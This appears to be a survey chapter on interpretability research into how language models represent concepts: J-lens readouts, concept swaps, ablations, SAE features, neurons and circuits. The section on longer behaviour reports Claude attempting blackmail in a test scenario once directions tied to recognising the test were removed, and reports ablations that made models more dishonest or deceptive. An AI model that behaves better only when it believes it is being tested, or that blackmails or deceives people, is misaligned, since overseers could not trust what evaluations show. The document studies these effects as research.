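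The best-supported claim is that early layers mostly represent the current word and its immediate surroundings, middle layers represent broader topics and concepts, and the last few layers prepare the next token. The J-lens and dense features support all three stages, and the neuron probes support the first two. The exact boundaries of 38% and 92% apply only to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other models need their own measurements. The mixed embeddings provide some independent support for the 38% boundary, but they test only the identity of a country.

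The SAE reconstruction scores neither support nor contradict this order, because they measure how accurately a dictionary rebuilds a vector, not how abstract its features are. A model could have a high score after the first layer and abstract concepts in the middle layers. Explained variance may drop with depth only because a dictionary of the same size has more to reconstruct, so the drop doesn't show that people can understand less of what the model represents there.

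## Removing and swapping concepts: small share, large effect

Reconstruction scores and readouts show what an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, researchers change part of an activation, run the remaining layers as usual, and see how the output changes. These interventions are the main evidence that J-lens directions affect the output, although the directions explain at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would.

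### Variance and importance

As earlier examples showed, a component with little variance can still have a large effect on the output if later layers respond strongly to it. But high variance is some evidence that a direction matters. Ostrow and colleagues found that the final layer of four open models responds more to small changes along principal components than along random directions. In Qwen3-14B, the response to principal components after the first five was as strong as the response to the directions that the J-lens favours.

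### How a swap works

Most of the interventions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchange one concept for another. To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers look for the amounts c₁ and c₂ that bring c₁ × spider + c₂ × ant as close as possible to the activation h. They then exchange the two amounts:

h_new = h + (c₁ − c₂)(ant − spider)

Suppose the spider direction is (1, 0, 0), the ant direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (3.3, 0.4, 5). The activation contains 3 times the spider direction plus 0.5 times the ant direction. Swapping these amounts gives 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.3, 2.4, 0). The third coordinate stays at 5 because both directions are zero there, so the activation becomes (2.3, 2.4, 5).

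A swap exchanges the amounts an activation already has along two directions, so it changes nothing if both amounts are zero. Injection instead adds a direction at whatever strength the researchers choose. It can change the output through a direction that ordinary activations never contain, so it is weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

A successful swap shows that later layers read the concept from those directions. It doesn't show where the model computed the concept, or that the model has no other copy. A removal that has no effect is also ambiguous. If a later layer takes the larger of two copies, removing either one changes nothing, even though the model reads both.

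### From spider to ant

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model must identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top prediction changed from "8" to "6".

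Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the swap doesn't work just because the "ant" direction overlaps with the direction for "6" and so promotes the answer directly. If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

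Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, considers a related possibility in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" to get Paris, without representing France as an intermediate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude because, in the layers where the model should be between the two steps, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer.

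A further check used the arithmetic problem "(4+17)*2+7=", for which the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the swap can't just have been promoting one fixed answer. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

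### Comparing J-space with the rest of a concept

Swapping J-lens directions doesn't show that they are special, because the rest of the activation might contain the same concept in a form that works just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues split the concept vectors and probes described earlier into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each separately.

The researchers used the concept vectors in the verbal-report test, in which the model silently picks an item from one of fourteen categories and then names it. They used the probes on 90 two-hop questions.

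| | Verbal report | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | New item is in the top five predictions | New answer is the top prediction |
| Swapping single J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Swapping the remainder with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows the result of a test of how the remainder has its effect. Later layers might detect the new concept in the remainder and write that concept into J-space. To block this, the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, which suggests that it had worked mainly through J-space.

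However, holding these coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place, so if the researchers change the remainder from China to France, later layers still receive "China" from J-space. The 6% therefore shows that the remainder rarely overrides a conflicting J-space part. It doesn't measure how effective the remainder would be without that conflict.

The verbal-report result also follows partly from the method, since the J-lens selects directions that make the model more likely to output a given word. The two-hop result is more surprising because the model never outputs the intermediate concept.

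### What happens when both parts have the same length

In the verbal-report test, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same size, which favours the J-space part of a concept vector. That part typically has about 6.5% of the vector's squared length, so it has about 25% of the length (√0.065), while the remainder has about 97% (√0.935). Rescaling both to the same length therefore enlarges the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder.

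The 59% and 5% therefore compare the two parts at equal lengths, not in their proportions in the model. In those proportions, the remainder could have the larger effect. Suppose an item needs 10 extra points to reach the top five. At equal lengths, the J-space part adds 12 points and the remainder adds 6, so only the J-space part is enough. At 25% and 97% of that length, the J-space part would add about 3 points and the remainder about 6.

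Another experiment makes such a reversal less likely. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it noticed. While the model read the prompt, they injected either the J-space part of a concept vector or the remainder, each at a range of strengths. At its best strength, the J-space part produced correct reports nearly as often as a pure J-lens direction did. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at strengths several times larger. Those strengths roughly restore the original proportions, since the remainder is naturally about four times as long as the J-space part. The rescaling may still account for some of the gap between 59% and 5%.

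The paper describes no rescaling for the two-hop test. The J-space part held 10–15% of the squared length in that test, so the remainder was 2.4 to 3 times as long. If the researchers kept these proportions, the shorter part redirected the answer more than twice as often as the longer one, which is stronger evidence than the verbal-report result. If they equalised the lengths, the same caution applies, with a smaller factor.

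The other swaps and removals are unaffected, including the spider example, because they don't compare a J-space part with an enlarged or shrunken remainder.

### Where swaps fail

If many parts of the model use the same direction for a concept, one swap should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "France" for the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China each time.

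Results were less consistent across a larger set of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, less often for months, rarely for animals, and in none of the 48 trials for number words.

Swaps mostly failed when the original concept's J-lens direction was only weakly present. This fits the formula, since a small c₁ leaves little to exchange. The model may process small whole numbers outside J-space or represent them along directions other than those of the number words. The J-lens does capture some numbers, since swapping 21 and 42 worked in the arithmetic example. But swapping the 4 or the 17 in the same example had almost no effect, so the model probably does the first addition outside J-space.

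According to Nanda's review, interventions can also fail because each J-lens direction only approximates the one the model uses. The approximation may be good enough for reading a concept, but removing it leaves some of the concept behind. Strengthening the intervention to compensate also increases the error.

### One fact, two kinds of task

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the same piece of information always passes through J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage and answered a question that depended on the passage's language, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French." In another, the model read text with line breaks at a regular width, and the task depended on the number of characters per line. There, the researchers swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties.

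| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |
| Give the line length | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | F | S |
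| Continue the text with line breaks | Break near the usual width | Break in the same place |

Swapping the language (tested on eight passages) or the line length (eleven passages) consistently changed the answer when the model had to state that information or use it for an unusual purpose. Swaps had little or no effect when the model only had to continue the text or detect a foreign sentence.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the language tasks, including those where swapping it made no difference. A concept's presence in a readout therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is using it for the task. In the line-length experiment, by contrast, numbers were almost absent from the readout when the model was just continuing the text, and appeared when a question required them.

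The language swap is the weaker test because the researchers applied it only to the question's tokens, so the model could still get the language from the passage through attention. The line-length swap covered every position, so attention to unswapped tokens can't explain its result. However, if the model tracks line length along directions that the J-lens doesn't find, the swap would not change them.

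### Removing the strongest J-lens directions

At each token, over a band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten strongest J-lens directions and removed the activation's components along all of them at once. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, since removing those could simply stop it from saying the right answer. A heavier ablation covered more layers.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks:

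| Effect of the heavy ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding answers in a given text, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
| Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |
| Depended on the format | School maths problems, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its working |

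The ablation changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text much less than its answers to two-hop questions. The maths result also makes sense if J-space holds intermediate results, because a model that writes those results down doesn't need to keep them in J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a divide between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The answer format could also explain it. Most of the tasks on which performance held up provide the possible answers or the text that contains them, while most of those on which it fell require the model to produce an answer itself. Recognising a correct option may take less information than recalling it.

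Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need J-space. The paper gives recalling a single fact as an example of automatic processing, yet performance on trivia questions dropped sharply.

Removing the same direction can also have different effects at different depths. In 63 prompts, a sentence implied an answer without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre. The model then had to give either that answer or a different one, such as another country. Removing the "France" direction in late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it in early workspace layers had little effect when the model was supposed to say "France", but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The model seems to need the early representation to avoid the implied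 answer.

### Effects on longer behaviour

Interventions are harder to interpret when the model writes many tokens, because each token affects the ones that follow. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Sonnet 4.5 then identified the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

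They conclude that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. Nanda points out the simpler possibility that the ablation mainly stops the model from writing that it is being tested, and that the absence of this sentence then changes what the model does. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

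In another experiment, the researchers finetuned Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked for them, then tested its honesty without asking for reflections. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so on this test it didn't make models more dishonest in general. On a second benchmark, removing such directions made both models more deceptive and reversed only part of the finetuned model's improvement.

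Ablating J-space also made several Claude models describe their own experiences in more mechanical language. Changes of the same size along other directions had little effect. The models became similarly detached when describing another person's feelings, so the ablation seems to affect how they write about experience in general.

### Removing SAE features

Researchers can also intervene on features from a sparse autoencoder. Suppressing a single feature for suspicious content reduced how often Claude recognised the blackmail scenario as a test. Liu, Joshi and colleagues removed hundreds or thousands of features at once to test whether they help models process stories (*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, October 2026).

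The researchers rated texts from 1 to 5 on three properties: agency (how prominent the characters are), event sequencing (how clearly the events follow one another) and world building (how vivid the setting is). They then selected the features whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the texts' average ratings. This gave 695 features in GPT-2 Small, 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B, or between 0.1% and 0.6% of the features in each model's SAEs.

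Setting these features to zero raised the prediction loss most on the texts that were most like stories. The correlation between a text's rating and the increase in its loss was 0.83 to 0.86, compared with about zero for random sets of the same size. In generated text, average agency ratings fell by 1.86 points for Gemma and 1.53 for Llama, while removing random features lowered them by 0.36 and 0.06. In a blind comparison of Llama outputs, human annotators judged the version with random features removed more story-like in 78 of 90 pairs.

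The features didn't divide neatly into the three properties. Liu and colleagues assigned each feature to the property it correlated with most strongly, then removed one group at a time. Without the agency features, Llama gave general repair instructions when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle. But removing the agency group also reduced event sequencing more than removing the event group did, and removing the world-building group had no particular effect on world building.

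| Benchmark | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for an English story | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Questions about everyday narratives (CosmosQA) | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) | +2.6 | −0.3 |

These figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing random features. As expected, accuracy fell on the narrative tasks but not on the science questions. Accuracy on story completion in Russian, Chinese and Hindi also fell for Gemma, but not clearly for Llama. Results on benchmarks for false or unsupported statements were mixed.

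The random sets are a weak control because they match the chosen features only in number. Most SAE features are inactive on any one text, so removing a random set usually changes much less of the activation than removing the chosen ones. Features that are equally active but unrelated to stories would be a fairer comparison. Some of the chosen features also seem to concern grammar more than narrative. One Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86 is labeled "punctuation and sentence endings". Delisle and Tan also found that deleting SAE features can make them look more important than they are.

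Liu and colleagues tested the selected features only as a group, so the experiment doesn't show what any one of them does. They also didn't measure how much of the variance these features account for, which could be much more than their share of the dictionary.

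## Weights, neurons and circuits: where concepts are written and read

Researchers study a model's weights, neurons and circuits to find which parts write a concept into the activation and which respond to it there, because swapping "spider" for "ant" doesn't show this. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that researchers think carries out a particular task.

Researchers often describe a computation as "localised", but the word has three meanings. The computation can happen within a band of layers, as the J-lens suggests for abstract concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can need only a few units for any one token. Or it can use the same units for every input of a certain kind.

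Suppose a model does all its computation for geography questions in one layer of 1,000 neurons, and each question needs ten of them. If the ten are always the same, a researcher can learn how the layer handles geography by studying those ten. If each question needs a different ten, a hundred questions could involve all 1,000 neurons.

### How strongly MLP layers respond to concept directions

A neuron responds strongly to a direction if its input weights point the same way. If many neurons in a layer respond to the same direction, the layer's output tends to be long. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures this with a quantity called MLP gain. The researchers feed a vector of length one in the chosen direction into the next layer's MLP, measure the length of the output, and divide it by the median output length for random directions. If random directions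 typically give an output of length 0.2 and the direction for "spider" gives one of length 2, its gain is 10.

J-lens directions have a gain near 1 in the early layers, about 10 in the workspace layers, and lower in the last few. The directions that individual neurons write to have a gain near 1 at every depth.

The high gain may partly follow from how the J-lens works. It picks out directions that affect the final layer, and directions that the next MLP amplifies are more likely to do so. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the gain of SAE directions, grouped by lens-kurtosis, which is high when a direction gives a few tokens much higher scores than the rest. The top 1% of features by lens-kurtosis had the highest gain, and the bottom half had a gain near 1. This comparison is less open to the same objection because lens-kurtosis depends on how peaked the scores are, not how large, so grouping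 by it doesn't simply select directions with large effects.

In the early workspace layers, the top SAE features had higher gain than the J-lens directions. The researchers take this as a sign that single-token directions only approximate the directions the model uses.

MLP gain is a rough measure because the MLP receives one direction in isolation. In a real activation, the same direction is mixed with many others, and a neuron's response depends on the whole mixture.

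### Reading early and writing late

The researchers also looked at individual neurons, which have input weights that read from the residual stream and output weights that write to it. They took 2,000 SAE directions from each of six lens-kurtosis groups and found the direction that best matched each neuron's input weights. If the matches were unrelated to lens kurtosis, each group would supply the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the group with the highest lens kurtosis supplied up to 42%, and the group with the lowest supplied 6%.

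Output weights showed the same preference, but it peaked in the late workspace layers. This suggests that many neurons read J-space content soon after it appears, while most of the writing happens later. Some of the late writing may just prepare for the next token, since J-lens directions in late layers are close to those the unembedding reads.

In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. J-lens directions interact strongly with the value and output matrices of particular heads, and less strongly with the query and key matrices. These directions therefore seem to matter more for what attention copies than for where it copies from.

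One result in this analysis doesn't depend on the J-lens. Around the start of the workspace layers, the directions that MLP neurons write to also interact with attention weights more than random directions do, but the effect soon disappears. Like the experiment with mixed embeddings, this is evidence of a real change at that depth.

### Weights that suggest a connection nobody uses

Weights show which parts of a model could affect which others, but not what happens on real text. In the Djokovic example, the England direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the cooking direction is (0, 0, 1). A neuron that reads along the cooking direction would also respond to England, with a weight of 0.8, although England has nothing to do with cooking.

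*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections like this. It defines an interference weight as a connection through the residual stream between two interpretable components that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such weights can be large even if the two components are never active together. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. To have a model small enough to examine fully, Turner and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer. They scored each connection by how much it changed the output and whether it helped.

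In one analysis, Gurnee and colleagues partly allow for this by counting only connections stronger than 99.9% of those with random directions. This excludes most accidental overlaps, but a connection can be strong and still go unused. Removing components from the running model is therefore better evidence.

### The attention heads that relay concepts

Gurnee and colleagues did this with attention heads that seemed to specialise in copying J-space content from one token to another. Multiplying a head's output and value matrices gives a single matrix, W_OV. When the head attends to a position whose activation contains the direction v, it adds W_OV v to the current position, scaled by the attention weight.

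They scored each head on two properties. The first is gain, the average length of W_OV v for J-lens directions compared with random ones. The second is whether the head keeps the directions distinct. A head that turned "red" into "blue" and "blue" into "red" could have a high gain but would pass on the wrong words. A direction scores 1 if the head's output matches it better than any other direction, 1/2 if it is the second-best match, and so on. They compared the average score with the average for random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well gets zero.

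They ranked the heads in the workspace layers on both properties, judged each head by its worse rank, and called the top 1% broadcast heads. Most were in the first half of the workspace layers. As a control, they applied the same random rotation to all the J-lens directions, which keeps the angles between them, and selected heads for the rotated set. These heads scored much lower on both properties, so the angles between the directions can't explain the result.

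Removing the broadcast heads changed the J-lens readout considerably. In the most affected layers, 67% of the original top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% after removing the random heads.

The effect on introspective reports was larger. When the researchers injected a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought, it correctly named the concept in 54% of trials. Without the broadcast heads, the rate fell to 9%, while removing random heads raised it slightly. Removing the broadcast heads also reduced experiential language, by about a third as much as removing J-space content had.

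The same small set of broadcast heads serves many inputs, so these heads are close to localised in the sense of using the same units each time. But even in the most affected layers, two thirds of the readout remained, so much of it must come from elsewhere, such as other heads or the MLPs at the same position.

### What counts as one neuron's job

In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings:

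activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The gate and the up value are both weighted sums of the input. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the gate is strongly negative, the neuron's activation is close to zero. If the gate is positive, the activation has the same sign as the up value, so the neuron can add its output vector w or its opposite, −w. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles, and each can have its own meaning.

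In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be before it is ignored. For example, one neuron is most active on text about the *Titanic*, but it also activates more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines.

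Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to have several functions started with one and gained the others by extending it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" had nothing in common.

### How many neurons a token needs

Whether weak activations should count depends partly on whether the model needs them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper comes from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. This Qwen model is a mixture of experts, so each MLP layer consists of many smaller modules, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

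In each layer, the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons (7.8%) with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. This raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2 nats per token, the increase would be 0.058 nats, which would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%.

This is strong evidence that the weak activations do little in this model, at least for ordinary prediction. But the test did not alter the model's shared expert, which processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that with the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together achieves the same loss with about 12%.

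inneratom-ai then applied the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, this study fixed the increase in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

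| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

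The two studies are compatible. Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons on any one token but a larger number of them, so a complete account of one token gets longer. The number matters more to someone reading that account, and 286,000 neurons are far too many to read one by one. That count covers all the layers, though, so it isn't comparable with the 50 or 100 active features of an SAE, which describe the residual stream at one layer.

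Both studies rank neurons by how strongly they activate, not by how much they affect the output. A strongly active neuron can still change the output little if its output vector is short or points in a direction that later layers don't use. A better ranking would probably need fewer neurons, so these figures are best treated as upper limits.

### Whether experts make neurons cleaner

Goodfire's choice of model may also matter. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared neurons in mixture-of-experts models with neurons in dense ones, using probes that each read only a few neurons. Across twelve models, neurons in experts responded to fewer unrelated concepts, and the difference grew as the router chose a smaller fraction of the experts. The experts seemed to specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects like biology.

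The router may account for some of this. If it sends an expert only tokens related to brackets, any neuron in that expert will appear to respond only to brackets. inneratom-ai checked this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. The result may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

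The number of neurons a token needs and the router's sorting do not establish whether Cammarata is right that 90% of poles have one main job. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each neuron had one clear job.

### How well descriptions predict a neuron

To study neurons' jobs, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

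The researchers also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron. It would be harder to tell a passage about the *Titanic* from one about another shipwreck.

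Simulation is a more demanding test. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predicted values restored 73% of the maximum possible with this kind of replacement. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions capture what the neurons respond to rather than just summarising the examples.

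### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, so by the usual test the neuron is polysemantic. But in both cases its output pushes the model towards the token "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name.

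This distinction explains why many neurons can respond to unrelated inputs even though a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% of the sampled cases, or fewer. The figure is a share of cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. A neuron that added one concept through w and another through −w would never add both at once. Shone and Dunlap also read the output vectors with the J-lens, which might miss a second concept that has no single-token name.

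They then moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is surprising, because the J-lens is designed to correct for changes in how a model represents concepts from layer to layer. Both can be true if the directions change only gradually, or if most of the change happens in early layers. Llama-3.1-8B may also differ from Claude here.

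Even if a model's neurons had no superposition, other parts of the model could. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The reasons given are that compression is much more necessary in the stream, which has to carry information from every layer in relatively few dimensions, and that overlapping features in both places would create too much interference. On this view, a neuron can have a clear function even though its input and output directions overlap with those of many others.

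### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap found that a particular fact usually can't be traced to a single neuron, because they had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong.

Suppose ten neurons each add one point to the score for "Paris", and "Paris" leads the next-best answer by 6.5 points. Removing any single neuron leaves a lead of 5.5 points, so none seems necessary. The answer changes only after seven are removed.

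The neurons that helped the model recall a fact generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it. For the capital of France, these neurons might represent France, French cities and capitals. Recalling the fact would then depend on the combination of neurons, and the same neurons could help the model recall many other facts.

This also makes it difficult to delete a fact by editing a few units. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

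### Whether a task has its own circuit

Even if a model needs only a few neurons for each token, it may need different ones for different examples of the same task. Li and Subramani tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, true-or-false logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they paired 1,000 prompts with slightly altered versions that had a different answer, and estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference.

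EAP-IG estimates a unit's contribution to the output by multiplying the change in its activation between two prompts by the gradient, which is how much the output changes relative to a small change in that activation. If the activation differs by 2 and the gradient averages 0.3 along the way from one prompt to the other, the estimated contribution is 0.6. RelP replaces the gradient with a different signal that it passes backwards through the layers.

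The top 10% of units form the circuit for one prompt. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. Li and Subramani then measured two properties:

- Consistency is the share of an average prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- The specificity gap shows whether a circuit matters mainly for its own task. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 35, the gap is 25 points.

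They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units, and once with individual neurons:

| Units | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Large components recur from prompt to prompt, but they matter about as much for other tasks as for the one being studied. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few recur from prompt to prompt.

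The size of the components explains much of the first result. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads, so 10% of its components is 23 units. In the Gemma circuits that EAP-IG found, more than 93% of the units were MLP layers. Each task's circuit therefore contained most of the model's MLP layers, and removing it would damage performance on almost any task.

A neuron consistency of 3.9% is low but well above chance. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 prompts' circuits. In a model with 230,000 neurons, 3.9% is about 900 of the 23,000 neurons in one prompt's circuit. These few neurons matter a great deal for most tasks. On average, removing the neurons in a task's circuit lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons, and the difference was about half of the model's original accuracy. The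 difference was small for true-or-false logic, and removing the neuron circuit for completing sentences about Mary and Tom did not change accuracy on that task.

Some of the variation probably comes from differences between the prompts. A question about magnets and one about photosynthesis belong to the same science benchmark, but if neurons represent concepts, the two should activate different neurons. Consistency was higher for true-or-false logic and for a colour-copying task, both of which use a narrow range of words.

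### Features and methods

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using features from publicly released SAEs as a possible compromise between large components and neurons. The feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than the neuron circuits and about equally specific, with a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' earlier finding that neuron circuits are as sparse as circuits of learned features. The SAE comparison covers only one model, but it suggests that changing the dictionary won't by itself produce a short, stable list of units for each task.

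The choice of method is a bigger problem. The overlap between two circuits is the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either. For large components, the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while those that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. If each circuit had 23 units, the first pair would share 16 or 17 and the second pair about 9. A published circuit may therefore reflect the method more than the task, and a claim about where a model performs a task needs support from more than one method.

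### When sharing is the point

A circuit with low specificity can still be informative. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP layers and three attention heads, all large components, appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Components like these may do general work that every task needs.

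A model can also reuse a more specialised mechanism. Goodfire found an "addition module" in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that helps answer "What is 7 + 9?", "What is two days after Friday?" and similar questions about months. Removing it should impair performance on all of these tasks. A test that treats the tasks as unrelated would count the module as unspecific, although it has a clear function and a precise location.

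How much circuits overlap also depends on training. When Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B during training, consistency was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a way to make circuits easier to read by training transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero. On the tasks studied, these models had smaller circuits than dense models with the same loss. Each unit has few connections, which helps make the circuits readable and leaves less room for interference weights.

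## Independent tests of the vocabulary-direction findings

The main J-space results come from experiments Anthropic ran on its own closed models, so outsiders can't repeat them. Other researchers have tried the same methods on open models, with mixed results.

### The commissioned review

Anthropic showed Neel Nanda a draft of its paper and asked for a public review. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, posted on LessWrong, separates four claims:

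- Models have a "cognitive space" that stores some intermediate results while they process a token.
- The logit lens and the J-lens both give access to it, and the J-lens works better.
- The J-lens is useful in practice, for example in safety audits.
- The cognitive space resembles the global workspace of neuroscience.

Nanda accepts the first two, is partly persuaded by the third and takes no strong position on the fourth.

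The review also suggests why the lens works. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other associated facts before the text shows which will matter. Many later computations might use "basketball", so it is efficient to store the concept along one consistent direction. One of those computations outputs the word, so tracing the word's score back to the middle layers should lead to roughly the same direction. The word usually appears several tokens later, and the logit lens does not account for that delay. In Anthropic's own comparisons, a J-lens restricted to a single token was only slightly better than the logit lens.

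The same reasoning implies that the lens will miss some directions. For example, a model may have a direction for a fact that only one circuit uses, or a direction for twenty-two even if the only numbers in its vocabulary are single digits. Nanda is also unsure whether the paper's more detailed claims about J-space hold for other models.

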